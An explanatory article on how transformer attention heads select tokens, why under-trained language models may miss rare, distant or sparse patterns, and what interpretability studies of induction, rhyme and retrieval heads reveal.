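# Attention as pattern detection in transformers, and what under-trained models miss

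## How attention selects tokens, and what it means to be under-trained

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Attention is the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. At every position, units called attention heads compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match a learned pattern, sometimes across thousands of tokens.

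A common idea is that a transformer with too little training finds the obvious patterns in text and misses the subtle ones. Good evidence supports some versions of this idea. But people use "subtle" for at least four properties of a pattern and "under-trained" for at least three conditions of a model, and evidence about one combination may have little bearing on another.

### Prediction, loss and the residual stream

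For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), for example, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that define it, in small steps that lower the average loss. Nobody specifies which patterns to find. A pattern affects the parameters only by how much learning it would lower the average loss over all the training text, most of which doesn't involve that pattern.

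Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table. The vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer contains a set of attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. The heads and blocks add their outputs to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Halfway through the layers, the vector at the word "bank" may also contain the information that the text is about rivers, because a head has copied it from another position. Only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer without any layers can at best reproduce how often one token directly follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

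### How a head scores tokens

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query describes what the current position should match, the key describes what a position can be matched on, and the value holds what the head will copy from that position if the match succeeds. The head then takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every token so far, including the current one, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It leaves out later tokens because the model has yet to predict them.

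Two more operations turn these dot products into weights. The head first divides each one by √d, where d is the number of entries in the key, because sums over more entries tend to be larger, and very large scores would leave almost no gradient for training. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern for the current token.

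The fragment "keys near the old shelf" should continue with "are", not "is". In this example, the query at "shelf" is (3, 2, 0, 1). The numbers are invented, and queries in real attention heads often have 64 or 128 entries, few of which have a clear meaning.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 1, 0, 1) | 12 | 6 | 0.928 |
| near | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
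| the | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.006 |
| old | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.017 |
| shelf | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.046 |

The most distant token gets 93% of the weight. Its score is only 3 points above that of "shelf", but the exponential turns those 3 points into a twentyfold difference in weight. Suppose each token's value is a single number, +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else. The weighted sum is 0.928 − 0.046, or about 0.88. A final learned matrix converts this sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at "shelf", where it makes "are" more likely.

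Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern, and the value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines how an attended token affects the head's output. In principle, a head can therefore attend to the right token and copy nothing useful from it. Heads in later layers can match on information that earlier heads wrote. Induction heads depend on this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

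### Where distance enters the score

Nothing in this calculation refers to position. The score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

and the subscripts only identify which vectors to multiply. Move "keys" a thousand tokens further back and, as long as its vector stays the same, it still scores 6. Shuffle the earlier vectors and the head's output is unchanged.

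In a longer text, more tokens compete for the attention weight. If 1,000 unrelated tokens with a score of 0 stand between "keys" and "near", each adds 1 to the softmax total, and the weight on "keys" falls from 93% to 28%. To hold 90% of the weight, a match needs a score of about 9.1 against 1,000 such tokens and about 13.7 against 100,000. So even where distance itself does not lower the match's score, a head that has to find one token in a long text needs a larger gap between that score and the others than it would in a short text, and training has to produce that gap.

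Language depends on word order, so practical models add position information, most often by rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A dot product depends on the angle between two arrows, so the rotation affects the score only through the difference between the two tokens' positions. The pairs rotate at different speeds. With four entries and the original settings, one pair rotates by a full radian per token and the other by a hundredth of a radian. In the example above, the first two entries contribute 11 of the 12 points in the score for "keys". At a distance of four tokens, they would still contribute 10.9 if they were in the slow pair, but −4.9 in the fast one, and the match would fail. A head with 128 entries has 64 pairs, the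 slowest of which takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn. Slow pairs therefore suit matching content over long distances, while fast pairs suit a head that must pick out a token at a particular position, such as the one immediately before. Training determines which pairs carry which information.

### Where the idea comes from

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss at different positions in a 1,024-token window during training, and concluded that the model learns short-range information first and longer-range correlations only later. The order was not strict, since even modestly sized models trained on eight-token windows could beat their largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens of a text. The large models apparently still had short-range patterns to learn when training ended.

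Later that year, the essayist Gwern stated the idea more broadly in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which was prompted by GPT-3. In Gwern's account, which is a narrative rather than an experimental result, a model first learns that "e" is more common than "z", then which words exist, then which words appear together, and eventually "even subtler aspects of language" such as consistent pronouns. This last stage is hard partly because errors have become rare and partly because the relevant text is increasingly distant. Gwern also warns that "cursory training" can end with a solution that has low loss but lacks important pieces. The essay attributes this to a model, dataset or computing budget that is too small or too uniform, which is a broader explanation than stopping early.

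The phrase "ever more subtle patterns" comes from an aside in Beren Millidge's September 2022 blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. The post asks why people with similar brain sizes differ so much in ability, and one of its candidate answers assumes that each further reduction in loss requires subtler patterns than the last. Millidge proposed a mechanism in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025). A network learns many features of its data in parallel, each at a speed proportional to how much of the variation in the data it explains, so it finishes learning the features that explain the most variation first. Millidge compares model size to the width of a telescope and training to exposure time, because increasing either resolves finer detail. Mathematicians can derive this behaviour for networks without nonlinearities, but it is a hypothesis for ordinary networks,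 and Millidge marks the post "pretty uncertain".

Millidge's follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), attributes the supply of fine detail to hierarchy: each finer distinction in the world is rarer than the one above it, but there are correspondingly more of them, so every level holds about as much to learn as the last. The post also corrects its predecessor by arguing that a long tail of rare events is necessary for this but not sufficient. A large collection of biased coins can have such a tail, but a learner has nothing more to learn from it after estimating the biases.

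*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the claim about rarity. It treats knowledge and skills as discrete chunks, which a network learns one after another, starting with those needed most often to predict text. If the k-th chunk is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/kᵅ⁺¹, and every missing chunk adds the same amount to the loss when it is needed, then after n chunks the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/nᵅ. This is the smooth power-law curve researchers see when they train larger models or use more data, even though the network learns each chunk all at once.

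In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of real text and tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. The loss on a typical token stays high, drops within a fairly short interval, and then levels off at a lower value. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the midpoint as the token's learning time. Runs with different random seeds gave very similar learning times for the same token, which indicates that the timing depends on the text and not on chance. Summing these drops, which happen at different times for different tokens, reproduces the smooth overall loss curve.

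These accounts concern a model's predictions as a whole. When a model misses a pattern, it may well be because no attention head has learned to match it, but it could also be that a head matches it and the feed-forward blocks fail to use the match. We cannot tell from loss curves which of the two has happened.

### Four kinds of subtle pattern

Gwern's example of a subtle pattern is the pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things". The pattern is obvious to a human reader, since the cue is a few words away and almost perfectly reliable. On Gwern's account, it is hard for a model to learn because guessing between "he" and "she" adds one bit of loss on a single word, which is less than 0.02 bits per character when averaged over a sentence of about seventy characters. "Subtle" here means that the pattern contributes little to the average loss, which can happen for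 more than one reason.

A pattern may be rare in the training text. Wang and colleagues found that models learn tokens that are frequent in the corpus earlier, and infrequent ones much later. Token frequency only roughly tracks pattern frequency, though, because predicting a common word can depend on a rare pattern.

The cue may be **unreliable**, meaning that it occurs often but shifts the odds only a little. By the usual two-standard-error rule, it takes about 25 examples to distinguish a cue that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss, and 10,000 for a cue that is right 51% of the time. None of the learning-time measurements by Wang and colleagues isolates this property.

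The cue may be **distant**, many tokens before the word it predicts. Wang and colleagues measured how much context each token needs before the model reaches 90% of its full predictive performance. Learning times rose steadily with that length, including beyond 256 tokens. They plotted this trend separately from the one for frequency, so it may partly reflect the fact that long-range regularities are also rarer. The direction of the trend agrees with other work. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) cites several studies in which networks learn progressively longer-range correlations during training, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the amount of text a model needs to the length of context it can use.

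A pattern may also be **sparse**, meaning that the answer depends on a few particular tokens among many. Such a pattern can be common and perfectly reliable, and its cue can be close by, but it is hard to learn because the model must find which tokens matter while its attention is still spread over all of them.

The four often occur together in natural text, which is why experiments on artificial data matter so much for this question. There are also other sources of difficulty. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. It learned the short ones first and the long ones last. Rarity therefore cannot explain the order, which probably depends on the number of steps needed to reach the answer.

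### Three ways to be under-trained

"Under-trained" usually means trained on too few tokens for the size of the model. This usage owes much to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best split of a fixed computing budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised that, given ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had used the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. GPT-3 had also been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

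Developers now train models on far more than the twenty tokens per parameter that became a rule of thumb. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collects figures for 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning). The median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for dense models below one billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and a hundred billion. OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, trained on 6 trillion tokens according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), or roughly 860 per parameter. Developers do this because a smaller model that has trained for longer is cheaper to run for every later request, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that training small models heavily is also the best use of compute once the budget includes generating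 many answers per question.

Even at the Chinchilla ratio, a model has not learned all it could. "Compute-optimal" means the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, and the same model would reach a lower loss if training went on. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where E is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the cost of limited size, and the third is the cost of incomplete training on limited data. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a larger model means fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint gives αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. The third term is therefore never zero at the optimum. The two exponents come out nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes, and in that case a compute-optimal model loses about as much to unfinished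 training as to its limited size. With an exponent of 0.35, fifty times more tokens for the same model, from 20 per parameter to 1,000, would cut the third term to about a quarter. These numbers are rough, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published fit describes the reconstructed data poorly. But Kaplan and colleagues, with a different formula, also concluded that compute-efficient training stops well short of convergence, at about 10% above the loss the model would eventually reach.

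A model can also be under-trained on one pattern while it is over-trained by the Chinchilla standard. A pattern that occurs once per billion tokens appears 300 times in 300 billion tokens and 15,000 times in 15 trillion. Whether either number is enough depends on how reliable the cue is and how hard it is to find. A model trained only on windows of 1,024 tokens gets no examples of a dependency that spans 5,000, however many tokens it trains on, and this gap can't be detected from the ratio of tokens to parameters.

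Finally, training can stop on a plateau. If tokens behave as Wang and colleagues describe, a model may have seen plenty of examples of a pattern and still show almost no improvement in loss on it, because the drop would have come shortly after training stopped. Their data also include tokens that the model had not learned by the end of training. Some of these presumably needed more training, while others, such as a stranger's surname at its first appearance, would stay unpredictable however long the model trained. Both kinds have high loss in the finished model, so telling them apart requires a longer run.

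## What finished attention heads respond to

Researchers study a trained model's heads by examining their weights and recording where they attend in many texts, because loss curves can't show which patterns the heads match.

### What a single head can match

The QK and OV circuits each reduce to one matrix. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current token and xⱼ the residual stream at an earlier one, then, leaving position aside, the score is

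score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d

where W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices. The product of the value and output matrices, W_OV, converts xⱼ into the vector that the head adds at the current position if it puts all its weight on token j.

In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, a head's input from the residual stream contains little besides the token itself, so both circuits become lookup tables over the vocabulary. One gives the score for every pair of current and earlier tokens, and the other gives the effect of every attended token on every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues examined such tables, each with about 2.5 billion entries. The large entries combine into what they call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the head makes more likely. After an earlier "keep", for example, "in" should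 lead to "mind" and "at" to "bay". By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in such a model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made that same token more likely to come next.

The split into two circuits also causes errors. The OV circuit has no access to the current token, so a head that attends to "keep" pushes the prediction in the same direction whether the current token is "in" or "at". A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. They follow from the architecture, so longer training can't remove them from a single head that handles both phrases, although other heads and later layers may compensate.

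### The induction circuit, token by token

Induction heads, which appear rather suddenly during training, use two attention layers to continue repeated text. Given the text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" without any information about the family, by finding the earlier "Aunt" and repeating what followed it.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. Its OV circuit copies that previous token's identity into the residual stream, using different directions from those that encode the position's own token. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

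| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the query "Aunt"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | Sally | "the token before was Aunt" | yes |
| 3 | waved | "the token before was Sally" | no |
| 4 | . | "the token before was waved" | no |
| 5 | Aunt | "the token before was a full stop" | no |

At position 5, the induction head's query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to "Sally". Its OV circuit copies that token and makes "Sally" the likely continuation. The head doesn't need to attend to the first "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In a one-layer model, the key at "Sally" can't contain anything about the word before it, which explains why they found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

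To test this account of induction heads, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which could not help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The circuit therefore implements a general rule about repetition, which also applies to sequences that never occurred in training. When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. A later correction to one of the paper's diagrams shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so real induction heads can match on more than one preceding word.

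### From repeated words to rhymes

Most regularities in text are looser than exact repetition. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's tool of the same name to study how heads in the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 handle some of these looser regularities. The tool lets researchers browse a head's attention patterns over a broad sample of text. Induction heads in the model's early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely.

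One of these heads responds to rhyme. In a poem where one line ends in "dream", the head attends from the later word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction can't explain this, since "gleam" hasn't occurred before. Luger and colleagues split the head's score into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for recognisable properties. The largest contribution came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the OV side, the main value feature was "the current token is a line break" and the main output feature was "say a line break". The head copies the line break exactly as a literal induction head would, and the fuzzy matching happens entirely in the QK circuit.

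Other heads matched words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. In every case the calculation is the same dot product as in literal induction, but the heads use different features from earlier layers. A rhyme head needs a feature for vowel sounds, which English spelling indicates only roughly. A model that misses rhymes may therefore have the head but lack this feature.

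### Heads with less obvious jobs

Few heads are this easy to describe. Luger and colleagues re-examined an early-layer head that earlier work had linked to line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of how long its lines are. They found that it also does two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits long words into multiple tokens, and the head attends from a later token to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret". The tokenizer also splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. They checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and found that the head's queries, keys and outputs each fell into three separate clusters.

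When tested with different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the feature contributions had shown any sign of this limit.

A head in the middle layers was harder to characterise. Earlier work had found that it selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its most strongly activating texts contained such a question. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud. It also worked on sentiment labels and two-speaker dialogue, and each time it attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The features for "relevant" were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues guess that this is one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

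The most surprising case is a head that responds to things that don't belong together. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. In a test on 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", each with one foreign city, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98% of sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance.

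The head can pick out a foreign city without representing "foreign". Its QK circuit lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and the softmax gives their share of the weight to the city that is left. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposites. After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found a mean similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and +0.01 between that query and the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

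This head's attention looked far less orderly in ordinary text. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes features related to Zambia at "a". The later head then read those features as part of its key. This is another case of K-composition, which can't be identified from the later head's attention pattern alone.

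Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the idea that the head responds to mismatches. But the median was only 0.27 for the 51 other African countries, which are just as out of place in the story as Ivory Coast. The mismatch therefore explains only part of the 0.87 weight, and Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the head.

### Splitting a score into features

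These case studies rely on a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Suppose the residual stream at the current token is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and at the earlier token a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Since the score is linear in each of the two vectors, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

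score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + bias and error terms

The score here leaves out the division by √d. For example, if a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3 and the matrix gives the pair 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 points to the score. Researchers sort the pairs by size and read the descriptions of the largest ones. The error terms contain whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

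Kamath and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to combine two heuristics, one that matched any name and one that matched the names of aunts and uncles. When the text read "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features contributed independently. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle in the query matched the same feature in the key. The first pair is literal induction, the second is a fuzzy match, and both add to the same attention score.

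They then intervened to check whether these features cause the prediction. In the "Aunt Sally" text, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, shifting the "correct answer" features from 1945 to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

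The method explains scores but doesn't directly explain weights, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores only by hand. In the multiple-choice case, error terms obscured how the model had identified the correct answer.

Two studies from February 2026 find the relevant directions without a feature dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses in advance. They collect queries together with keys that match on this property and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same. For each group they average the product of query and key, and then they subtract:

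ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. The singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ranked by strength, then shows how many dimensions the head uses for the property and which ones.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open model whose heads have 128 dimensions, some heads pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits or vehicles, from a list. Each category took up a single dimension. When the model was given a list such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z" and asked which box held the jam, some heads found the answer using both the jam's position in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and the word "jam" itself, which took nine or ten. Swapping the values in both sets of dimensions between two boxes moved most of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, while swapping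 random dimensions did almost nothing. Some attention stayed on the right box, so the heads also respond to other properties.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, apply the same decomposition to W_QK itself:

score = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term compares the current token with one direction, uₖ, and the earlier token with another, vₖ, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. These directions need not be meaningful, but Franco and colleagues proved that they align with features under certain conditions, and confirmed it in a small artificial model whose features they could observe. When they trained a head to respond to four pairs of features of unequal importance, the first direction aligned with the most important feature at around step 1,500, and the next one settled by about step 4,000. Millidge proposed the same strongest-first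 order for whole networks, although here the pairs differed in their effect on attention rather than in how often they occurred.

The features in real language models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms account for most of the attention on any one token, as they should if directions align with features. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model with 64 dimensions per head, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the heads that earlier work had linked to this task, one to four terms were typically enough, and the number fell during training. When they rotated the directions at random, the effect disappeared. The result covers heads already known to matter for one narrow task, and it doesn't identify the features. It is also compatible with a head like the answer-selecting one in Claude, which may use few directions on any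 single text and many across all texts.

| Method | What the researcher needs | What it gives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature pairs (Kamath and colleagues) | a trained feature dictionary | a described cause for each part of a score | misses what the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | a property named in advance | the dimensions a head uses for that property | can't discover unexpected properties |
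| Singular vectors (Franco and colleagues) | only the weights and a text | a short list of candidate directions | the directions come without a meaning |

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers used to treat a high attention weight as a sign that the token was important. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models that classify texts or answer questions. Most of these models had a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

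In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the output was to the word and how much the output changed when they deleted it. Agreement was weak. On film reviews, the rank correlation with the sensitivity measure was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also searched for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and usually found them. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but it made the same prediction when they moved the weight to other words, chiefly "was". They argued that attention on "waste" therefore couldn't be the reason for the prediction, or at least not the only one.

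In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that some of these tasks hardly need attention. When they forced the model to weight all words equally, its score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Its score on hospital records of possible diabetes patients fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights did matter for that task. They also objected that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

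Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to make predictions similar to those of the original models but with different attention weights. They then gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information that another network could use about which words matter. The exception was a task about types of anaemia, where the alternative weights worked just as well.

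It is doubtful how far this applies to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate centred on text classification with LSTMs, where even random attention weights do little harm, while translation models get much worse when attention is spread equally over every word. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) study transformers and argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that can affect the output, and report that it has a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

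In an LSTM, the vector at "waste" also contains information from the words around it, so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on that word. One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons suggests that this mixing weakens the correlation, which rose to about 0.65 on film reviews in a model that processed each word separately before applying attention. Transformers have the same problem, as the Zambian features at "a" show. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the induction head's attention pattern is informative, but that anyone who looked only at patterns would misjudge the previous-token head, which affects the prediction by changing where another head attends.

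The objection therefore applies to reading importance directly from attention weights, but much less to interventions on features. When Kamath and colleagues removed a feature from the keys at "Sally", the heads computed new attention weights and the prediction changed. The experiment didn't have to impose weights that the model wouldn't produce.

Interventions have their own weaknesses, which Kadem and Zheng (2026) review in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant. Later heads may also compensate for a missing one. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the repetition of "Sally". When they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

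### Accurate models with unreadable attention

To close brackets correctly, a model needs to identify the last bracket that is still open. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the expected pattern of a head attending to the last open bracket.

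The attention patterns also differed greatly between training runs. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between the resulting patterns. It averaged 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received position information, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

Even models with uniform attention, which puts the same weight on every earlier token, reached more than 99% accuracy on bracket sequences. This can work if the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth. When the second layer adds up these labels, each matched pair cancels out and only the open brackets remain. The feed-forward block can then pick the deepest one. A model can therefore handle a dependency on one particular token without any head that attends specifically to that token.

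The models differed more on inputs unlike their training data. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was well below perfect, and models whose matched pairs cancelled less exactly tended to do worse. Many models had learned only an approximation of the rule, which was not apparent from their good results on short sequences.

Wen and colleagues warn against judging a component in isolation, but say their findings don't contradict work that traces whole circuits in a particular model. The models they studied were tiny, with a single head per layer, and large language models clearly contain some readable heads.

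Some of the attention connections in larger models appear to be unnecessary. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two finished models further with a penalty on every connection between tokens. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B ended up using 0.44%, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. When the sparse GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, the few heads responsible showed clear induction patterns. Explaining the same behaviour in the original GPT-2 took many more heads.

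This doesn't prove that the original model relied on the same few connections, since the extra training may have reorganised it. The texts were also short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so the result doesn't show how many connections a model needs over thousands of tokens.

### Patterns the model failed to learn

All these methods describe what heads do, but they are much less suited to finding out what a model has missed. A feature dictionary comes from the model's own activations, so it has no entry for a property the model doesn't represent. Browsing the texts that activate a head most strongly can even miss things the head does well, as with the head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions.

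Researchers also can't conclude that a pattern is missing just because no single head matches it. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to imitate an attention layer with a set of simple features. When they tied each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that several heads often share a job, although Luger and colleagues say they still have no confirmed example from a real language model. The bracket models show that a feed-forward block can do the selecting instead.

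A researcher who already suspects a particular gap can test for it, for example by trying every year from 1000 to 1999. But such a test settles little about the head that stops at 1986. Another head may handle 1987 to 1999. If none does, rarity is an unlikely reason, because those years are probably among the most common of the thousand in modern text. We also can't determine from the finished weights whether longer training would have closed the gap, because they don't show how many examples the model saw or whether the head was still improving when training stopped.

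Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that often attend over long distances, including retrieval heads. Most of the examples above come from single sentences or short passages, where even the earliest token competes with few others for attention.

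## Disabling heads that fetch distant information

A retrieval head attends to a needed item far back in the text and copies it to the answer. Researchers have studied these heads mainly by looking for heads that seem to fetch the item, disabling them, and checking whether the model can still answer.

### The needle test

Most of this work uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), the needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by a random five-character code of letters and digits, and the haystack comes from public-domain books. The code is new in every test, so the model can't know it from training. Recall is the share of tests in which the model gives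 all five characters correctly.

This pattern is subtle because the cue may be thousands of tokens away and the answer depends on only a handful of tokens. The cue is also perfectly reliable, unlike many distant cues in ordinary text.

### How researchers detect retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, discovered retrieval heads with the needle test. They checked every head at each step while the model wrote its answer. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is also the token the model is writing. The head's score on one test is

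retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

so a head that copies 3 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.3. Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In four families of models, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, and roughly half or more scored exactly zero.

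Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to enjoy good weather in San Francisco. A model with some of the heads masked might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and once all of them were masked, it wrote a fluent but invented answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

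Wu and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B, which handles 4,000 tokens, with a version trained further to handle 80,000. Mostly the same heads retrieved information in both models, so training on short texts had already produced them.

Bayram uses a quicker detector. It measures how often a head's most-attended token lies in the needle, using only the position where the answer begins. The threshold is again 0.1.

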